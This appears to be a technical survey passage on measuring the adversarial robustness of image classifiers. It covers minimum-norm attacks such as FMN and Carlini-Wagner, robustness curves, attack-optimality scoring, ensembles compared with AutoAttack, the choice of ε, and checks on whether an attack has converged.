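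A simple example shows why c matters. Suppose the shortfall is 1 at the original image and drops by 2 for each unit the attacker moves in the best direction, so the boundary is at a distance of 0.5. After a move of length d, the attacker's objective is d² + c(1 − 2d), which is lowest at d = c. If c is 0.2, the search stops at 0.2, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.5 or more, the search ends exactly at the boundary. In a real network, a large c is also a problem, because the early steps then move toward the target class almost regardless of the perturbation's size. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations.

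They therefore search for the smallest c that works for each image. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The choice of f made a larger difference. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as the best did. Versions based on probabilities instead of logits did badly because their gradient is tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the boundary. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary.

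Two practical details also affect the distances. Every value of the altered image has to stay between 0 and 1, so Carlini and Wagner write the image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value. They also round the image to the 256 levels of an 8-bit file before counting a success, because a minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary and rounding can push the image back across it.

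### Shrinking the radius after each success

The search over c is slow because each new value of c means another complete attack. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, removed c altogether. Their attack, FMN, is a form of PGD in which the permitted radius changes at every step. It tracks the lead of the correct class, meaning its logit minus the highest wrong one, and each iteration works as follows:

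1. If no step has fooled the model yet, FMN sets the radius to the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. The estimate is the lead divided by the size of its gradient, as in DeepFool.
2. If the current image fools the model, FMN stores the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. It then shrinks the radius by a fraction γ, or to the size of the smallest stored perturbation if that is smaller still.
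3. If an earlier image fooled the model but the current one does not, FMN enlarges the radius by the fraction γ.
4. FMN takes a gradient step that reduces the lead, projects the result back inside the radius and clips it to the valid range.

With a radius of 10/255 and γ at 0.05, one success shrinks the radius to 9.5/255 and another to about 9.0/255. A failure then brings it back to about 9.5/255. The search swings back and forth across the boundary while it slides along it toward the original image. To make the swings die out, γ follows a cosine curve over the K steps of the run:

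$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big)$$

It starts at 0.05, falls to about 0.025 halfway through, and ends at 0.0001. The gradient step size shrinks in the same way. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, begins with an unlimited radius so that the first steps are unrestricted.

An earlier attack, DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm), also adjusts its radius at each step, but it works only for ℓ2 and always stretches the perturbation to the full radius. FMN lets the perturbation stay smaller than the radius, so it also works for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues gave several attacks 1,000 queries per run and tuned the settings for each image. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.23 with FMN and 4.22 with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack had too few queries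 for its search over c. FMN often got within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 queries. It did slightly worse than DDN on another MNIST model, perhaps because that model's gradients are noisy and nearly flat around clean images.

APGD-min applies the same idea to APGD. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, kept APGD's updates and checkpoints but shrank the radius after each success and enlarged it after each failure. The step size scales with the radius. When the attack halves the step size at a checkpoint, it resumes from the best adversarial example found so far.

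### From distances to a robustness curve

Write d(x) for the distance an attack finds on image x, and set it to zero if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. For n test images, robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy, never rises, and drops to 50% or below at the median distance. The whole curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as is any robust accuracy measured by attack.

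The following made-up distances, in units of 1/255, are for two models tested on the same five images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Uneven model | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

Counting the images with distances above each ε gives two robustness curves, in percent:

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
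|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven model | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

At 4/255 the even model leads by 40 points. The curves meet at 6/255, and at 8/255 the uneven model leads by 20. Both rankings are correct, each at its own perturbation limit. An attacker limited to 4/255 could fool the uneven model on two images and the even model on none. An attacker allowed 10/255 would fool the even model on every image.

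The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. When the area covers every ε up to the largest distance, it equals the average distance, which is 7.4/255 for the even model and 8.6/255 for the uneven one. The uneven model scores higher because two of its images are very hard to attack, but that doesn't help someone who expects small perturbations.

A distance-based attack is not necessarily weaker at a fixed ε. Pintor and colleagues tested FMN and PGD on an undefended ImageNet classifier with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, giving each attack 1,000 queries per image. FMN fooled the model on 65.8% of 1,000 images, and PGD on 61.7%.

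### Scoring an attack over the whole curve

Robustness curves can also rank attacks, because on a given model the better attack finds smaller distances and so produces a lower curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at others, so its success rate at a single ε is a poor measure of its strength. The area under the curve avoids this problem, but it also depends on the model's clean accuracy, which makes areas from different models hard to compare.

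The Attack Optimality Index corrects for that. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, introduced it as "local optimality", and Scionis and colleagues gave it its present name. An evaluator runs a whole pool of attacks on the model and keeps the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. These distances give the lowest curve available, called the attack frontier. Let ε₀ be the value at which the frontier reaches zero, A_a the area under attack a's curve up to ε₀, and A_* the area under the frontier. Then

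$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. An index of 0 therefore means the attack found no successful perturbation in this range, and an index of 1 means it matched the best result on every image.

Suppose two attacks, P and Q, produced the distances for the even model, each finding the smallest perturbation on some of the images:

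| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to 10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| Attack Q | 8 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 8.4 | 0.62 |
| Frontier | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7.4 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at 10, so distances above 10 count as 10. For P the index is (10 − 7.8)/(10 − 7.4), or 0.85. Neither attack alone reaches an index of 1, but running both and keeping the smaller distance does.

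### How implementations differ

Cinà and colleagues used the index to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the original developers' code. They ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a forward pass through the model and a backward pass for the gradient each count as one query. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest successful ε by first doubling or halving ε and then narrowing the range.

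On CIFAR-10, the highest average scores were 97.6% for APGD with target classes under ℓ∞, 92.9% for DDN under ℓ2, 93.2% for PDPGD under ℓ1, and 98.4% for σ-zero under ℓ0. Nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its raw size does not determine the step length, and none of the top scorers uses a fixed step size.

The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code ran it:

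| Attack and test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (Art library) | One random start or five |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

The query limit partly explains the gap under ℓ1. Art's version uses five random starts at each ε, so it runs out of queries before it can try smaller values. The extra starts would help in a test at one fixed ε with enough attack effort. The ImageNet gaps are more worrying because they come from a default setting that an evaluator might never check.

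The DeepFool code in Torchattacks could crash on certain labels, and FMN's ℓ0 version in the Foolbox library crashed during projection. Other attacks ran to the end but failed on images where they should have succeeded. With no limit on ε, an attacker can replace an image with one from another class, so every attack should succeed on every image. Foolbox's version of one boundary-following attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2. Foolbox's DeepFool passed this check with 98.6% but scored only 40.6% on the index. It finds adversarial examples quickly, with about a quarter of the gradient computations that DDN used, but its perturbations are much larger than necessary, so a curve drawn from its distances alone would make a model look far more robust than it is.

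### Ensembles under a query limit

No single attack in AttackBench matched the frontier, and Scionis and colleagues asked how to approach it by combining attacks. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per test. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and APGD-min, though not every attack works in every norm. They ran each attack for up to 1,000 queries, then added runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, where the attack allowed it, runs from five random starting points.

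They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and kept the other 13 for testing. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average index most per added query, stopping at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can begin with the smallest and continue later. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble consists of one run of FMN (800 queries), APGD-min with cross-entropy (800) and APGD-min with DLR (2,400).

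AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at a single ε and does not measure perturbation distances. To compare it with the ensembles, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines to form a curve. The first four numeric columns give average indices over the 13 held-out models, in percent. The last two count the models on which the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the standard ε alone.

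| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The advantage under ℓ2 is convincing because it also appears at the standard ε, where no interpolation is involved. The largest ensemble reduced robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and on one ImageNet model it left 15.5% compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. Under ℓ1, the average gain at the standard ε was 0.6 points. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most published claims use, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 models at the standard ε, by 0.2 points on average across all 13. The ensembles' slight lead over the whole ℓ∞ curve may be partly due to linear interpolation, which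 overstates accuracy wherever the true curve falls below the straight line between two measured points.

AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, so the ensembles could not be compared with it under that norm. With 12,000 queries, they scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack averaged 192 queries per image on the weakest held-out model, where images are misclassified early, and 6,691 on one of the strongest. However, those queries give only one point on the curve, while the ensemble produces the whole curve with a fixed number of queries.

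These percentages depend on the attacks in the pool. If a third attack found a distance of 4 on the first image of the even model, the frontier's area would fall from 7.4 to 7.2, and P's index would drop from 0.85 to 0.79 although P had not changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks. On a model whose gradients are useless, every attack in the pool could fail, and an ensemble would still score close to 100%.

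The same caution applies to a shortcut they suggest. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model at once, since more queries can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the established model's curve is close to the truth, but a stronger attack might still lower that curve too.

### Rankings that move with ε

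Scionis and colleagues also ranked all 30 models with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

Some changes in the ranking are expected as ε varies. As ε approaches zero, the models are increasingly ranked by clean accuracy. At very large ε, every model's robust accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can decide the order. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped places above the standard ε, so most of the changes in that norm must happen below it.

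One case that is harder to dismiss involves two CIFAR-10 models, which had 71.1% and 58.9% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The second model does better at larger ε and is slightly ahead by area under the curve. Its developers trained it against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, whereas the first model was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the collection achieved. They then divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve built from these largest distances. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under ℓ∞ ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

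However, the index still involves a choice of ε, because it gives equal weight to every value up to the one at which the best model fails on the hardest image. The model that ranks first under ℓ∞ scores 87.7%, four points ahead of the next, but at ε = 8/255 its robust accuracy is 66.5%, while two other models have 67.8%. Its lead in area must come from other values of ε, so whether it deserves first place depends on whether those values matter.

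### Which values of ε are meaningful

An ε is too large once the attacker can change what the picture shows. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray. A classifier must give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. A curve may extend that far, but differences between models there don't reflect how well they recognize objects.

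Attacks can make images invalid at perturbation sizes well below 0.5. The 727 invalid images in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues came from attacks at only 8/255. Leaving them out of the test would raise the model's score from 73.71% to 79.5%. That figure is somewhat too high, because the raters looked only at the model's errors, and some of the attacked images it classified "correctly" may also have become invalid. An attack at 16/255 can make every change allowed at 8/255 and many more, so the share of invalid images could only be higher. At larger perturbation sizes, a CIFAR-10 curve therefore counts images that would also mislead a person along with the model's own mistakes.

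The limit depends on the data. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, because handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable after changes that large. For ImageNet's much larger images, Scionis and colleagues used a standard limit of 3.0 under ℓ2, six times the CIFAR-10 limit, but 4/255 under ℓ∞, half the CIFAR-10 limit. These limits are conventions and do not measure what a particular attacker can do.

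An ε can also be unsuitable because the developers trained for a different one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing, and attacked each version under ℓ∞ with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training | Clean | Attacked at ε = 0.1 | Attacked at ε = 0.2 |
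|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two adversarially trained models are about two points apart at ε = 0.1 and 60 points apart at ε = 0.2, so testing only at 0.1 would not reveal how suddenly one of them fails. Durgule concludes that robustness is specific to the training ε, but the figures support this only for perturbations larger than the training ε. The model trained at 0.2 did better at 0.1 than the model trained at 0.1, though its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. These results come from one small network and one attack, so the gaps may differ in other models, and stronger attacks could lower all the figures for the adversarially trained models.

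### The case for one standard ε

RobustBench ranks models at a single ε for each norm and dataset, even though rankings can depend on ε. One reason to keep doing so is that it prevents developers from choosing the ε that favors their own model. If they could choose, the developers of the even model would report results at 4/255, those of the uneven model would report results at 8/255, and both would claim first place.

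A fixed ε also makes results comparable over time. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% and that of Bartoldson and colleagues 73.71%, and these figures can be compared because both refer to 8/255. Developers know this value in advance and can train for it, so the ranking compares their methods on the same task. Without a shared value, scores can differ widely even when the method is the same. In Durgule's results, the same method and network gave 68.24% or 8.35% at ε = 0.2, depending only on the ε targeted in training.

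Finally, testing at a single ε lets the evaluator put all the attack effort into that value. AutoAttack does this, and under ℓ∞ it still slightly outperformed the 12,000-query ensembles at the standard ε. For a published claim, it makes sense to keep the result at the standard ε as the headline figure and measure it with the strongest fixed-budget attack available. A minimum-norm run can then supply the rest of the curve, up to the point where people would no longer agree on the label. If the curve drops steeply just beyond the standard ε, or crosses a competing model's curve near it, readers should see that alongside the headline figure.

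## Checking that the success rate has settled

Measured robust accuracy depends on both ε and attack effort, and the attack success rate can saturate, or level off, as either grows. If extra steps, restarts or queries no longer raise the success rate at a fixed ε, the attack may have found most of the errors it can find. As ε grows, the success rate eventually reaches 100% on every model and no longer distinguishes between models or attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against attack effort as well as against ε.

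### Accuracy against attack effort

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, then double the iterations and see whether it rises. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, with steps of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though they cite a case that took a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Larger perturbations generally take more steps, so a number of iterations that is enough at 4/255 may be too few at 16/255. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least ten random starting points.

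One long run of ordinary PGD can supply most of this curve. Durgule recorded the step at which PGD first fooled the model on each of 3,000 images. Counting the images not yet misclassified at each step gives the accuracy after that many steps. The step of first misclassification also separated stronger models from weaker ones better than the average loss did, because the loss followed similar paths on models with very different robust accuracy.

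*MemLoss* (2025) gives an example of a settled result. Its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD and 52.13% after 200, so with five times as many steps, the model misclassified only one more image in a thousand. Extra restarts also made little difference.

Adversarial logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that also pushes a model to give similar logits for an image and its altered copy. Its developers' evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that accuracy fell significantly with 100 steps, and its final tests used up to 1,000 steps. The method had made the attack slower without making the model more robust. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports that PGD's default settings failed in similar ways on related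 methods, and recommends searching over the attack's settings and using many restarts.

Sometimes extra attack effort raises every model's error rate without changing which is more vulnerable. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), tests with three random starts per image gave higher attack success rates on all four datasets, but the same kind of model remained more vulnerable. Extra effort can also reverse a ranking, so an evaluator can't assume the ranking will hold.

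### Forty-two encoders at 10 and 200 steps

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much results change between short and long attacks in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, where "budget" means attack effort, not ε. They froze 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on each to recognize 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the same 994 images on every encoder, using 10 steps of PGD in one test and 200 in another, with five runs per test at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10.

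Most of these encoders were ordinary pretrained models, and adversarial training was not a criterion for selecting them. The perturbation limits therefore had to be small to leave any accuracy to measure. The main limit was 0.25 under ℓ2, and a second set of tests used 0.375/255 under ℓ∞. Both are less than a tenth of the usual ImageNet limits for robust models.

Huang and colleagues report a survival rate, the share of initially correct images that the model still gets right after the attack. For ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, the rate was 60.1% after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. It was 5.9% in a related test with 500 steps, so the result had not quite settled at 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points and 13 lost less than 10.

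The self-adjusting step size of APGD does not prevent such drops. Under APGD with cross-entropy loss and the same ℓ2 limit, two of the encoders changed places:

| Encoder | Survival after 10 steps | Survival after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 38.1% |

ConvNeXt-Small led by 16 points in one comparison and trailed by 10 in the next, although both encoders faced the same attack each time. Using the same settings for both models therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison if one model's result is still falling.

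The 10-step survival rate did not predict these losses. Huang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.006 between the 10-step survival rate and the loss from 10 to 200 steps. This correlation is +1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

### Slack, shortfall and drift

A 10-step test produces more information than the survival rate, and Huang and colleagues used it to predict the later losses. They start with M, the correct class's lead over the runner-up in logits on the clean image. The gradient at the clean image predicts how far the best single step will reduce the lead, and L is this predicted reduction. D₁ is the reduction that the step actually achieves, and D_k is the largest reduction found with k steps of PGD. Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

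$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}$$

Slack, λ, is the size of the lead before the attack. Shortfall, κ, is the part of the predicted reduction that a single step failed to deliver. Drift, ρ, is the extra reduction that PGD achieved beyond the single step. Together they give the lead that remains after the attack, in units of L:

$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$$

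The image survives as long as m is positive. Only drift changes when the evaluator adds steps. The following made-up figures are for two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the attack (M) | 6 | 6 |
| Predicted reduction (L) | 4 | 4 |
| Reduction after a single step | 2 | 4 |
| Reduction after 10 steps of PGD | 5 | 5 |
| Slack | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortfall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drift | 0.75 | 0.25 |
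| Remaining lead (m) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both images survive with the same remaining lead, so they count equally in the survival rate. On image B, a single step caused most of the reduction and PGD added little. On image A, PGD more than doubled the reduction, and further steps may add more. Suppose 200 steps bring the reduction to 7 on image A and 5.2 on image B. Image A's drift rises to 1.25 and its remaining lead falls to −0.25, so the model misclassifies it. Image B's drift rises only to 0.30, which leaves a lead of 0.20.

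Drift is large when the best direction changes as the input moves, so PGD has to turn from its initial direction. Across 600 saved perturbations from six encoders, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.982 between drift and the reduction that PGD gained by moving sideways from the first gradient.

An encoder's median drift after 10 steps predicted its loss between 10 and 200 steps, with a correlation of +0.811. Because related encoders tend to behave alike, Huang and colleagues also resampled whole families of models, which gave a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95. The correlation was +0.882 on 11 held-out encoders and +0.819 under ℓ∞, where the longer attack took 100 steps. Without the division by L, the original correlation of +0.811 fell to +0.580.

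The pattern continued beyond 200 steps. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues ran a 500-step attack on images that had survived 200 steps. It broke 79 of the 283 images with high shortfall and high drift, but none of the 478 where both were low. A survival rate that has nearly leveled off is therefore less trustworthy when many of the surviving images have high drift.

Moving from 10 to 200 steps raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. The main text gives these figures as totals for the encoder pool, but an appendix describes them as the range per encoder. The first reading is more likely, because the nineteenfold increase fits the twentyfold increase in steps. Drift can help an evaluator choose which encoders to test with the longer attack. If there is time to test only 11 of the 42, the 11 with the highest drift are all among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing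 the 11 with the highest survival rate finds only five of the 17, about as many as a random choice would. The evaluator still has to run the longer attack on the chosen encoders, because drift does not give their final accuracy.

### Shorter attacks on adversarially trained models

The attack success rate may settle in far fewer steps on adversarially trained models than on ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues tested four robust encoders alongside ordinary ones with the same architectures, and none of the four lost any accuracy when the attack increased from 10 to 200 steps. The ℓ2 limit was 0.25, a twelfth of the usual limit for robust ImageNet models. Median slack was 4 to 39 units higher than in the ordinary versions, so perturbations this small posed little threat. The result doesn't show how many steps an evaluator needs at the larger ε for which such models are built.

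Kai Wang's tests in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* are more relevant because they used robust models at the standard limits. To save computation, Wang cut APGD from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB, which was ineffective against these models. Wang reasoned that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps and that extra steps rarely break robust ones. The study's robust accuracies were about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's, which Wang attributes to these cuts because the shorter attack missed some borderline images. Bartoldson and colleagues' model, for example, scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%.

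Some of this small rise may come from testing on fewer images rather than from the shorter attack. Wang used a random quarter of the test images, and at this accuracy the result on such a sample typically differs from the full-set result by about 0.8 points. Running 40 and 100 steps on the same images would separate the two effects. This would take two separate runs, because APGD places its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run. A 40-step run first checks whether to halve the step size after step 9, while a 100-step run does so after step 22, so stopping the longer run at step 40 would give a different result.

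ConvNeXt-Small and ResNet-18 faced the same attack settings, yet their order reversed. This weakens Wang's argument that, because every model faced the same settings, the shorter attack does not affect comparisons. The risk of a misleading comparison is greater in Wang's study because it compares published models with versions that have a new final classifier. This classifier's output can jump after a tiny change to the input, which makes its gradients less reliable. Wang therefore attacked it through smoother substitute models and with Square Attack, and reported gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10. If the attack needs more steps against the new versions than against the originals, part of that gain would disappear under a longer attack.

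### When ε is too large to separate models

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) shows how quickly the attack success rate can reach 100% as ε grows. On one dataset, AutoAttack succeeded on 56.39% of images at 1/255 and 94.41% at 2/255. On another, it succeeded on 99.67% at 1/255. At 8/255, the listed success rates are 100%. Two models could therefore both have 0% accuracy under attack at 8/255 even if their accuracies differ greatly at 1/255.

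An ε this large can also make an unfinished attack look settled. Huang and colleagues repeated their ℓ∞ tests at five limits, with 10 and 100 steps. The table gives medians over the 42 encoders:

| ε (in 1/255) | Survival after 10 steps (%) | Survival after 100 steps (%) | Loss per encoder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.69 | 56.05 | 6.81 |
| 0.375 | 48.71 | 33.89 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | 33.35 | 17.80 | 10.66 |
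| 0.75 | 15.13 | 4.68 | 6.40 |
| 1.0 | 6.15 | 1.32 | 3.75 |

The median loss is smallest at 1/255 because the encoders had little accuracy left to lose there. Ten steps were still not enough: judging by the median survival rates, the longer attack broke nearly four fifths of the images that had survived 10 steps at 1/255, compared with about a sixth at 0.25/255. Evaluators should therefore check for convergence at an ε that leaves accuracy well above zero, or also report the loss as a share of the images that survived the shorter attack.

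### A weaker attack or a smaller ε

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, encountered this ceiling when they rated 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. They used FGSM and ten-step PGD, with ε = 8/255, instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly every model without robust training to below 10%. Their robustness score is the geometric mean of the accuracies under the two attacks, each divided by clean accuracy.

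Robustness scores were more spread out under the weaker attacks, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 under AutoAttack. The spread mattered because the overall rating counts how many standard deviations a model is from the average on each quality. An adversarially trained model with a robustness score of 0.68 under AutoAttack would be about 21 standard deviations above the average, enough to outweigh the other eight qualities. The top five models in the AutoAttack version of the ranking were all adversarially trained.

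However, some of the spread under the weaker attacks comes from attacks that failed. Hesse and colleagues give average scores for groups of models with different training:

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary, with the longer "A1" recipe (600 passes over the data) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 models look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but they are barely more robust than other ordinary models under AutoAttack. The A1 recipe probably makes gradients less useful to simple attacks, so an evaluator who relied on the weaker attacks could wrongly conclude that the recipe makes models robust.

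The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD. A stronger attack cannot raise accuracy at the same ε, so the AutoAttack test must have allowed smaller perturbations than the FGSM and PGD test. The ordinary models still scored near zero. To distinguish the ordinary models from one another with a strong attack, Hesse and colleagues would have needed an even smaller ε, perhaps close to the 0.375/255 that Huang and colleagues used.

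Hesse and colleagues defend their choice by reporting that almost none of their general conclusions would change under AutoAttack, although the ranking of individual models would change substantially. They also point out that users can reduce the weight of robustness in the overall rating. That would keep robustness from dominating the rating, with no need for a weaker attack.

Reducing ε is better than weakening the attack for comparing ordinary models. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by different amounts for different models, and a strong attack at a small ε largely avoids this problem. At an ε as small as 0.375/255, though, no color value changes by even half a step of an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image as an ordinary file would erase the perturbation. Such a test can rank models, but it provides little evidence about attacks that arrive as image files.

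No single ε works well for a collection that mixes ordinary and adversarially trained models. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, so readers can see where each model's accuracy falls. For its ℓ∞ tests, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets ε separately for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This makes attacks easier to compare, because their differences would be hidden if accuracy were near its lowest or highest possible value. Since each model faces a different ε, the models can't be fairly compared by accuracy, but they can be compared by the chosen ε, which is close to the median distance that a minimum-norm attack would find.

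### A procedure for checking convergence

An evaluator can combine these checks as follows:

1. Fix the images and ε before starting. For a published claim, use the standard ε. If accuracy there is close to zero, add smaller values.
2. Run the attack and keep every adversarial example it finds. An image that has failed once stays failed, so random variation between runs cannot push measured accuracy back up.
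3. Double the number of steps and attack the surviving images again. Continue until accuracy stops moving over at least two doublings in a row, then do the same with restarts.
4. Report the accuracy at every setting, along with the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.
5. Switch to a different kind of attack, such as one with another loss function, one with target classes, or one that uses no gradients. If accuracy drops, repeat the doubling with the new attack.

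How flat the curve must be depends on the claim. If one model leads another by half a point, changes of 0.3 points per doubling are too large to ignore. A model that loses 0.4 points at each doubling from 20 to 1,280 steps loses 2.4 points in total, though any single doubling might look like a plateau. Runs of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 steps take 630 steps altogether, less than twice as many as the last run alone. Skipping images on which the model has already failed reduces the computation further.

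The last step is necessary because an attack's success rate can level off while the attack is still missing errors. One model in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation had 89% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with targeted DLR loss.

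## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

An attack stops finding new errors when few are left, or when it cannot reach the ones that remain. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure of how much an attack misses. A model's "obscurity" to an attack is its true error rate for perturbations up to ε minus the error rate that the attack measures. A stronger attack gives a lower bound on this gap. The paper tests a denoising network that cleans each image before an ImageNet classifier labels it, a design that had won a competition for adversarial defenses. Adversarial examples built against the classifier alone left 75% accuracy at ε = 2/255. PGD on the two networks together left 0%, so the obscurity to the first attack was 75 percentage points.

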